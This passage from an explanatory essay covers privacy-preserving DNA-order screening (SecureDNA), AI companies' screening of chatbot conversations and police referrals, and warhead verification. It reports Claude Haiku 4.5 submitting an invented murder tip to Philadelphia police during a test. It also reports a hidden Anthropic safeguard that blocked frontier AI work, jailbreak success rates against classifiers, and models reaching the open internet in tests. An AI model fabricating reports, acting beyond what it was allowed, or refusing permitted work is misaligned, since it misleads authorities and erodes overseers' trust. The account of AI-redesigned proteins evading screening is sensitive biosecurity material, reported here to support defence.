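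Experts disagree about how much this second secret matters. SecureDNA, a free system, is the leading attempt to protect both secrets. Its developers told Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, that they cared most about the privacy of orders. They considered the secrecy of the list less important because public documents already describe most known hazards. Sherman and colleagues still thought it an important goal, and pointed out that a much simpler design would suffice if the list didn't have to be secret.

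The developers are right about the hazards themselves, since every hazard in the 2024 database was already public. The extra cryptography is mostly for threats that scientists have not yet discovered, though it also hides which altered versions of known hazards the system can recognize.

### How SecureDNA checks an order

An international group of biologists and cryptographers launched SecureDNA in late 2022. One of them, Ronald Rivest, also helped write the case against Apple's plan to scan photos.

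The provider's computer first cuts the order into short overlapping windows, some only 30 base pairs long. A gene of 1,000 base pairs contains 971 windows of that length. The computer also translates the DNA into fragments of protein. This reduces a biological question to a simple check of whether two windows are identical. To also catch altered hazards, the developers add predicted variants that might still work. They leave out windows that also occur in harmless organisms.

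Hashing alone would hide the windows no better than it hides phone numbers, so SecureDNA mixes a secret key into each hash. It splits the key among several servers, using the same secret sharing that Apple used for its vouchers. In the published example, any three of the five servers can together compute the keyed hash.

A smaller version with three servers, any two of which are enough, shows how this works in arithmetic modulo 23. Suppose the key is 5. Each server holds a point on the line *y* = 5 + *x* rather than the key itself, so the first has 6, the second 7 and the third 8.

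1. A window in the order hashes to 2. The provider's computer picks a random exponent, 3, and sends the servers 8 (2³). This step is called blinding.
2. The first server raises 8 to its own number, 6, and returns 13. The second raises 8 to the power 7 and returns 12.
3. The provider's computer squares the first answer and divides by the second. That gives 8⁵, or 16, because 2 × 6 − 7 = 5.
4. The computer removes its random exponent by raising 16 to the fourth power, which gives 9. This works because 3 × 4 = 12, and in this example the twelfth power of each number is the number itself.
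5. The computer sends the 9 to the hazard database. If the window is on the list, the database already contains a 9, because 2⁵ leaves a remainder of 9.

The provider has obtained 2⁵ without learning the 5. The servers have received only an 8, which any other window could have produced with a different exponent. The servers also limit how many windows a provider can process, so that nobody can reconstruct the list by trying every known gene. Sherman and colleagues found a weakness in how the servers identified providers, which an attacker could have used to bypass those limits. They judged the risk low, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the weakness.

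| Who | What they can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The whole order, and whether it matches | The rest of the list |
| Operators of the key servers | How many windows the provider sends | The windows and the results |
| Operator of the hazard database | The order's length, and which masked entries it matches | The order and the hazards |
| The customer | Whether the provider will fill the order | The rest of the list |

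SecureDNA's advantage is that an outside organization can keep the list up to date for every provider without reading anybody's orders. Customers gain no privacy from the provider, which still sees the whole order. The database also returns a signed, dated receipt showing how many windows it checked and against which version of the list. A regulator could use these receipts, without reading any orders, to check that a company was screening, but they can't prove that the company made only the DNA it had screened.

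Blinding is the stronger of the two layers of protection because it hides a window from the servers however much computing power they have. The key protects data only while the discrete logarithm problem is hard to solve. Someone who could solve it and knew that 2 had become 9 would find the key, 5. With the key, the operator of the database could identify both the customers' windows and the hazards by testing guesses. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026 may therefore matter here too. Changing the key regularly would not help if each new one were as easy to find.

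### Letting legitimate users through

Some scientists have good reasons to order dangerous DNA. Suppose a scientist developing a poultry vaccine needs genes from a deadly strain of bird flu. She asks the biosafety officer, who is responsible for safe working at her institution, to approve the strain and sign an exemption certificate. She then attaches the certificate to her order and proves her identity with a one-time code or a hardware key that costs $20 to $30.

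The system then lets through hazardous sequences only if they are on the certificate. It notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact, so anyone using a stolen certificate would probably be noticed.

To give laboratories permission, the SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland certifies national authorities, which certify local officers, who certify the laboratories. This leaves most decisions to people who know the laboratory. But according to Sherman and colleagues, the foundation also generates the secret key and releases the software. Splitting the key therefore protects customers from a hacked server much better than from a dishonest foundation or a government that took control of the foundation.

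### Speed and false alarms

Baum and colleagues tested the system on anonymized orders for more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA, totaling about 67 million base pairs, from providers in the United States, Europe and China. Screening a typical order took less time than loading most web pages. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run, and the developers estimated that $50,000 worth of servers could screen the world's output of synthetic DNA for the next five years.

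More than 99 per cent of the sequences passed, and the system would have denied 0.41 per cent of the genes. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so none of the denials was a random error. On an early project page, SecureDNA predicted about one random false alarm in all of 2030.

This is a generous way to count false alarms, because a researcher who orders a virus gene for a vaccine is not an attacker. Baum and colleagues expected that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would initially be denied, or fewer than 36,500 a year. If one of those came from a would-be mass murderer, only about one denial in 36,500 would involve an attacker. That is far lower than the one in a thousand calculated earlier for cameras that watch everybody. But the cameras' alarms would put 8 million innocent people under suspicion in a single check, whereas a denied scientist has to ask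 her biosafety officer for a certificate.

The trial screened only about as much DNA as a very large provider might screen in two hours, based on the developers' figure of 300 billion base pairs a year. It is unclear how much of the market now uses SecureDNA. Sherman and colleagues found the team "extremely concerned about adoption", and providers can choose rival software or, in most places, no screening software at all.

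### What screening misses

In 2024, researchers linked to MIT, where several of SecureDNA's designers work, released the results of a test of 38 providers. According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, 36 of them shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the genome of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The customer was an invented organization with no laboratory. The 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test.

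Turning pieces of a genome into a live virus takes considerable skill. But checks on both the order and the customer had failed almost everywhere, so the consortium's 80 per cent share of the market is a poor measure of how much protection its members provide.

AI has added another difficulty, because software can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its predicted shape stays much the same. A team led by Microsoft tested whether screening would still recognize dangerous proteins after such a redesign. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reported that thousands of redesigned versions went undetected. The team then worked with the makers of the screening software to update it. The updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences,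 according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The redesigned sequences existed only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have worked as real proteins.

Providers often receive orders for pieces of a gene, which are harder to recognize than the whole gene. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) tested four updated tools on about 700,000 fragments from 5,505 sequences, and on about 170,000 harmless fragments for comparison. Two tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the single letters of DNA code). Of the other two, one missed many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better.

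The tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on 50-nucleotide pieces, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At least three of the four tools had already flagged each redesigned sequence in this test when it was whole, so the scores exclude most of the redesigned sequences that had been hardest to detect.

Laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the updated software without stopping the protein from working. But Wittmann and colleagues expect screening by comparison with known sequences to become ineffective if those tools improve enough. Software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does would be a better safeguard, but none is ready for use.

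### The rules in December 2026

The White House issued a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. It replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers.

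The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization, describes the U.S. policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the standards agency NIST has tested. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

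The policy should make screening more reliable, but it also creates records that somebody could misuse. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will hold eight years of information about scientists' work. SecureDNA hides orders from the screener, but the requirements that NTI lists do not include this.

The policy does not cover private buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that federally funded organizations make up roughly three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. The remaining quarter matters more than its size suggests, because a lone attacker would be unlikely to have a federal grant. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market, but neither has become law. American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and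 Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, which the think tank FAI published as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Under a mandate, responsible companies would no longer have to compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

The European Union is preparing a broader rule. Its proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

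Britain has had only voluntary screening guidance since October 2024. In August 2026 ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) adds that the law might require screening of both customers and orders.

China and India have no national screening policy, though large Chinese providers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium. Customers in the United States buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins argue that an American screening law covering that whole market could affect roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there.

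### The remaining gaps

An attacker needs only one provider to miss a dangerous order. Suppose ten firms screen independently and each catches 90 per cent of such orders. The chance that at least one would fill an order sent to all ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the first refusal promptly led to an investigation that stopped the buyer, he would in effect have one attempt, with a 10 per cent chance of success. Reporting flagged orders may therefore improve security as much as better software would, though it reduces customers' privacy somewhat.

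The 90 per cent in this example is still a goal. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want 90 per cent of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests by 2030, and more than 80 per cent to screen both orders and customers. They also want attackers to be unsure enough about which providers screen that they can't easily find a lax one. This makes public accountability harder, because naming the firms that fail would put pressure on them but would also show attackers which firms to order from.

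If a customer splits an order between firms, no single firm sees all of it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方 [Wang Fang], 2026), a Chinese report on the new American policy, relays this concern from Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped design SecureDNA. Screening short windows of DNA helps because each piece can set off an alarm by itself. Wittmann and colleagues think screeners would probably need information from other orders and about the customer to judge pieces that are ambiguous alone. Pooling that information would expose more trade secrets unless firms could compare orders in masked form.

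With a benchtop synthesizer, a laboratory can make DNA without a provider. The new American policy requires machines sold to federally funded laboratories to run only jobs that an approved screener has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. It doesn't cover the many machines already in laboratories. In Wang's report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that manufacturers are encouraged, but not obliged, to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back.

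A DNA synthesizer that checks what its owner makes is a form of client-side scanning, so some of the objections to Apple's plan apply. The owner can't read the list it checks against, and somebody with full control of the machine may be able to disable the check. But the scanner runs on a specialized laboratory tool, whereas Apple's would have run on phones that hold family photos and private conversations.

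### What the checkpoint makes possible

Bostrom's argument for watching everyone rests on the assumption that nobody can tell in advance who will attack. DNA screening doesn't require that prediction, because it controls something an attacker needs. Screeners don't have to infer anyone's intentions from their movements or messages, and they never scrutinize people who don't order DNA. A similar approach wouldn't stop someone from building a bomb that needed only glass, metal and a battery, because those materials are too common to control in this way.

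Even in biology, screening DNA orders addresses only part of the danger. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, and she would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help regardless of an epidemic's source.

Screening is practical despite its many false alarms because only a few laboratories need DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. Most of them already answer to a biosafety officer, and a certificate can clear them in advance. A similar check on fertilizer would stop farmers every day, and farmers have no comparable officer to vouch for them.

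The checkpoint also limits how the system can be repurposed. The operator of a masked list could secretly add a rival company's patented gene to find out which providers were receiving orders for it, and a government could block research it disliked. Those would be serious abuses, but nobody can use a list of DNA sequences to find protesters or read their messages. This protection comes from what the scanner examines, so it would hold even if every keyholder colluded.

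The system's weakest assumption is that dangers can be described in advance, because AI may eventually design hazards that resemble nothing on the list. Baum and colleagues predict that screening will fail once there are enough possible designs for the same harmful function. They suggest logging the hazardous designs that AI tools produce, so that screeners can look for them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins. Either measure would help only with tools whose makers cooperated.

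Baum and colleagues also propose keeping masked records of all orders and dividing the keys among trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search old orders for a hazard that nobody had recognized at the time. The prospect of being traced might deter some attackers, but not those in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

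## AI companies' screening of conversations

People type questions, plans and fantasies into chatbots, so an AI company may see an idea months before somebody is ready to make something and orders DNA from a supplier. More than a billion people now use AI systems, and the large providers screen conversations automatically. Providers usually have access to the text because the chatbot needs it in readable form to answer.

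Screening takes three forms, which differ mainly in what can happen to the user.

| Practice | What the company wants to know | What can happen to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate analysis | What many people use the chatbot for | Nothing, in its ordinary form |
| Narrow classifier | Whether an exchange would help someone make, say, a biological weapon | The chatbot refuses to answer |
| Human review | Whether this person is about to hurt somebody | The company closes the account or calls the police |

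### Studying millions of chats without reading them

Anthropic wanted to know what people used its chatbot, Claude, for without having its staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A language model writes a short description of some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details. Software then turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups.

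K-means is easiest to follow with single numbers. To sort 1, 2, 9 and 10 into two groups, the software might start with centres at 1 and 2. Each number joins the nearest centre, so the 1 stays alone and the other three go together. The software then moves each centre to the average of its group, which puts them at 1 and 7. The 2 is now closer to the centre at 1, so it switches groups, and the centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5.

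Next, a model examines a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, again without personal details. Clio discards groups that come from too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Instead of the chats, staff browse a hierarchy of the remaining groups, from broad topics such as writing help down to specific ones such as dark comedy.

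Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the right categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. To test privacy, they ran 5,000 real conversations through it and found no private information in the final summaries, counting as private anything that could identify even a 15-person business. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

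The privacy test is better evidence about accidental leaks than about deliberate attacks. A minimum group size protects someone only if the rest of the group is genuine. An attacker who filled a group with chats from his own accounts could try to make the summary describe the one chat that wasn't his. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from Clio's output, and gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum group size. Tamkin and colleagues explain that differential privacy, which would put a mathematical limit on such leaks, is difficult to apply to free text. In 2025, Google researchers proposed an alternative, Urania, which provides this limit by building its summaries from keywords chosen with added noise.

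For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic used Clio this way to find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic disclosed this practice, and it has to identify an account to ban it. But no outside keyholder has to agree before Anthropic removes the protections, so ordinary users' privacy depends on the company's own rules, much as ThinThread's masks depended on the NSA.

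Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it would probably miss the lone attacker whom Bostrom worries about. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". It can help correct other detectors, though. It showed that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging people's résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

To find a single event, a company has to search every transcript, and this is now practical. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet during tests. Such cases are much easier to define than a user's intention to kill.

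### Refusing to help with weapons

AI companies use classifiers to check each exchange as it happens for a few extreme dangers, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. A model generates the classifiers' training examples from a written "constitution" that describes what is and isn't allowed. One classifier checks the user's request and another checks Claude's answer.

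*Exstill* (2026), which gathers the companies' published figures, reports that the early version of Anthropic's classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent in the company's 2025 evaluation. By 2026 Anthropic put the extra computation at about 1 per cent. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the classifiers refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries.

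Companies can reduce the cost of screening by checking conversations in stages. If a careful classifier added 25 per cent to the cost of every exchange it examined, a company could run a quick filter first. A filter that added 0.5 per cent and passed on 2 per cent of the traffic would bring the total added cost to 0.5 + 0.02 × 25, or 1 per cent. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what its slower Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs the slower check in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait.

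At a rate of 0.05 per cent, a service that received a billion harmless queries a day would mistakenly refuse 500,000 of them. Because real weapon-makers are so rare, nearly everyone refused would be innocent. But a mistaken refusal does little harm and is easier to remedy than a mistaken police visit. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, for example, it let users continue an interrupted conversation with an older model that posed less risk, according to CyberScoop.

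The figures for missed dangers are less informative, because nobody can count the dangerous requests that pass unnoticed in real traffic. In the 2025 evaluation, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to defeat Claude's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

These classifiers don't have to establish what the user intends, which is one of the hardest problems in preventive policing. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever receives them, so a chatbot can withhold them from everyone. DNA screening has the same advantage.

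The range of things that companies screen for can still grow. In June 2026, after users complained, Anthropic said it would make visible a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that restricted work on frontier AI development. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic had argued that the restriction avoided helping the actors most willing to break its terms. That may be a good reason for a rule, but building an AI model is very different from mass murder, and the affected users couldn't see the safeguard.

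*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly released classifier whose developers generated its training data from a detailed constitution. The classifier outputs only whether a text is safe and, if not, the most likely category of danger. This output reveals little about the user, but the same method could be used to screen for any other subject with little more than a new constitution.

### When staff call the police

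Some conversations are alarming because of what the user might do, rather than what the chatbot might reveal. Software flags these conversations, an employee reads them, and the company decides whether to tell the police.

In April 2026, OpenAI published its current rule for when it notifies the police, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It does so when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user hasn't specified a target, a method and a time. Trained staff review the automated flags, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

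Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals. If ChatGPT has about a billion users, that is about one referral for every five million users. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it hasn't said how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including any particular figures.

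As evidence, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One concerned a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and barred him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Revealing less usually protects people, but if the lawyer is right, leaving out the replies also removed context that might have helped the defence.

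Anthropic has made at least two referrals, according to Brinsa's (2026) *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, which draws on press reports. On a Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

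A woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her on a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly or by what threshold. Four days is also a long time to wait if a threat really is imminent. Brinsa doesn't argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case.

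### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenes of gun violence over several days, and OpenAI's software flagged the conversations. According to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Some recommended it, but the company's leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI closed the account instead and later said that the conversations had not met its threshold, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

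Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then took her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She was 18. The RCMP, Canada's national police force, confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

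By 26 February OpenAI had changed its rules, and under the new ones it would have reported the shooter's messages to the police, according to *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town of Tumbler Ridge, and within days OpenAI published the more flexible rule it uses now.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general also says the company has refused to hand over the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). People outside OpenAI can't judge how clear the warning was without reading those chats.

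A November media report, relayed by Joveski (2026) in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, further alleged that ChatGPT gave the attacker practical help with weapons and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If any of those conversations took place after June 2025, closing her account did not keep her off the service.

The old threshold led to the wrong decision because it required the danger to be imminent. An attack eight months away isn't imminent, but a company that reads people's plans could warn of it early. Closing the account also meant that OpenAI could no longer see a danger it had told nobody else about.

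Even so, the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many other people described similar scenes that month and never hurt anyone. A call in June might have led police to search for and remove weapons, or only to have one conversation with the user. The province's claim that a call could have prevented the attack is plausible, but nobody can show that it would have.

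### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder, though it had no information about the case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The tip was unrelated to any system for reporting users.

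The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that the page contained no description. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not thought to forbid it from submitting forms.

The website's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the department on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, and the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar incidents had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access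 in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

The single spam message hardly mattered, but the incident suggests what would happen if AI systems could contact the police whenever a conversation seemed worrying, with no threshold and no person checking first. Officers would have to sort through plausible messages about crimes that nobody had planned. A filter strict enough to discard those would sometimes discard a real warning. A company may also not notice what its own model has sent, as the 81 days show.

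Companies will probably report more conversations because of Tumbler Ridge. A victim's family or a province can sue a company for failing to alert the police, while someone it wrongly reported may find it harder to win damages. The police can investigate each of the 200 referrals that OpenAI makes a quarter, but not 200,000. At that volume, many warnings would likely go unread, like those that American banks send to the Treasury.

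Structured transparency could let companies lower the threshold without sending police to so many homes. The first reviewers could judge a conversation with the user's name removed, and the company could release the name only if an independent clinician or a court agreed. The rules that Rijo and Brinsa describe include no such outside approval. Getting approval would take time, so emergencies would need a faster route and a review afterwards.

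### Screening inside a sealed server

Some companies have built AI services that are meant to stop even the provider from reading what users write. In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute for requests too demanding for a phone to handle. The phone first checks that the servers are running software whose fingerprint appears in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The servers delete the request after answering it, and Apple gives its staff no way to log in and read it. Outside researchers can inspect the published software.

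Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs the company's Gemini models in sealed hardware that, according to Google, hides users' data even from Google. These services extend the idea of a secure enclave from a single processor to a data centre, and they have the same weakness, which is that customers must trust the hardware. Apple designs its own chips, so even customers who doubt the company's staff have to trust the engineers who design them.

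A classifier could run inside the sealed server next to the model and block a dangerous answer without anyone outside learning that the user had asked. The server could also use differential privacy to publish noisy totals, such as the number of refusals each week. This would protect users' privacy better than Anthropic's present system, in which the company can read the conversations its classifiers check.

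Police referrals are much harder to combine with private processing, because a name and a transcript have to leave the server. Designers could allow this in narrow cases. For example, if a classifier's score passed a fixed threshold, the server could release an encrypted copy of the conversation, somewhat like Apple's safety vouchers, that the company and an outside body could open only by acting together. But the company could then promise users only that nobody can read their conversations unless its software finds them dangerous, and much of the case against scanning people's phones would apply.

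Private servers also make some threats harder to detect. A server that deletes everything after each answer can't connect conversations from different accounts, so it would miss a network like the spammers Clio found. Publishing the software would also let plotters study the classifier, so a company might have to publish only a fingerprint of the software and show the code itself to auditors.

For biological weapons these losses may be acceptable, because refusing to answer provides most of the protection. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, by contrast, needed no secret knowledge to fire a gun. A sealed service could have declined to discuss gun violence with her, but no employee would have known to report her.

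### Stored chats

Deleting conversations quickly protects people from uses that neither they nor the company foresaw. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*. The order lasted several months, and most of those users had nothing to do with the dispute.

Bankruptcy can have a similar effect. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported that month. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the officials' objection to including users' conversations in the sale of the business. In December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would receive user data,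 except for the accounts and data of people under 18. If the court approves the sale, a company that adult users did not choose will hold their conversations.

Quick deletion can also destroy the evidence needed to review a company's decisions. If OpenAI had erased the Tumbler Ridge conversations in the summer of 2025, nobody could now establish what its staff had read before they decided not to call the police. A company could reduce this conflict between privacy and accountability by keeping only the conversations that its reviewers had acted on or seriously considered, encrypted under a key shared with a court.

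### What providers cannot see or judge

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download an openly released model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and run it without a provider seeing the conversation. The developer can include a screening classifier, but the person running the model decides whether to use it. Careful plotters have the most reason to choose such a model, so screening is most likely to catch impulsive or careless people.

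The lack of screening on open models matters less while hosted models can give much more dangerous help than open ones. As open models improve, screening by providers will protect against fewer threats. Developers can try to leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data, which helps even when nobody monitors the model, but they have to do this before release and can't recall an open model if they miss something.

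The other difficulty is judging intent. Screeners can check a DNA sequence or a file against a list, but the sentence "I want to kill everyone at work" might come from a murderer, a novelist or someone who has had a bad day. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish a user's true intent, especially if the user misleads the model.

Even rules about content alone are hard to enforce. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged only 60 per cent of the conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 per cent in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Newer models can follow a story much better than the classifiers of 2024, but some uncertainty will remain. About a dozen people at OpenAI discussed the Tumbler Ridge account and disagreed about what to do.

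### The fear of repression

An authoritarian government could use the same tools to find dissidents. Officials could replace a passage about nerve agents in a classifier's constitution with one about criticism of the ruling party. They might also learn more from chats than from public posts, because people use chatbots as diaries. The analysis is also cheap, since summarizing ten conversations a day for each of 50 million people would cost about $89 million a year at Clio's 2024 price.

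Tamkin and colleagues respond to the general worry about misuse by pointing out that Clio's techniques are not new and that others had already built similar tools. They also limit who can see Clio's results, collect summaries instead of full conversations where they can, and have left out analysis by geography. They argue that publishing the design encourages good norms.

AI companies are right that a determined state doesn't need their help. China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, already require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to report users' illegal activities to the authorities. The argument is weaker for a democracy that later turns authoritarian, because its new rulers would inherit working classifiers, stored conversations and staff who were used to calling the police. This is the turnkey totalitarianism that Bostrom feared. The new rulers could also pass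 a law overriding a company's internal access controls.

A defender might also point out that an existing classifier trained to recognize biological weapons can't recognize dissent. But a company that generates its training examples by machine can train a new classifier much more easily than the police can retrain a drug dog. The company might refuse to train one for dissent, as Apple promised to refuse demands to detect other material, but a government could compel it or turn to a competitor.

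The danger depends more on what happens after an alarm than on the classifier. A classifier that only blocks answers and keeps no record could be used for censorship, but the secret police could not use it to find out who had asked a question. They could use a system that links alarms to named accounts and reports them to the authorities, as soon as somebody changed the definition of what triggers an alarm. Companies can therefore screen for knowledge of mass-casualty weapons without building most of what a repressive state would want, but they cannot do the same for threats like the one at Tumbler Ridge, where an alarm is useful only if it names a person.

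## Inspecting nuclear warheads and AI data centres without learning their secrets

A nuclear-armed state can refuse to sign a treaty, so it has far more say over an arms inspection than people have over how a company scans their chats or photos. It will admit inspectors only if they learn nothing that would help them copy its weapons, and the inspectors' government will believe the result only if the host could not have faked it. Physicists have been designing inspections to meet both conditions for more than a decade, and AI researchers are now looking for an equivalent for the data centres that train large models.

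### Why treaties counted missiles

American and Russian treaties have mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are large enough for satellites to see. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. It did not limit warheads in storage or short-range warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) cites an American estimate that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 short-range warheads.

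If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, a dishonest state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. A detailed image would expose a dummy, but it would also expose the design of a real weapon. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

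Inspectors could check for an agreed property, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but then the host would know exactly what a dummy had to contain. They could catch more fakes by comparing each object with a reference warhead of the same type, but this takes a much more revealing measurement. The traditional way to protect that measurement is an information barrier, a sealed computer that analyses the data and shows only a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the computer isn't leaking secrets, and the inspector that nobody has rigged the green light. Neither can check a modern chip thoroughly, because it has millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

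### Measuring a warhead without recording it

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) proposed a measurement that never records the secret, and explained it with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both.

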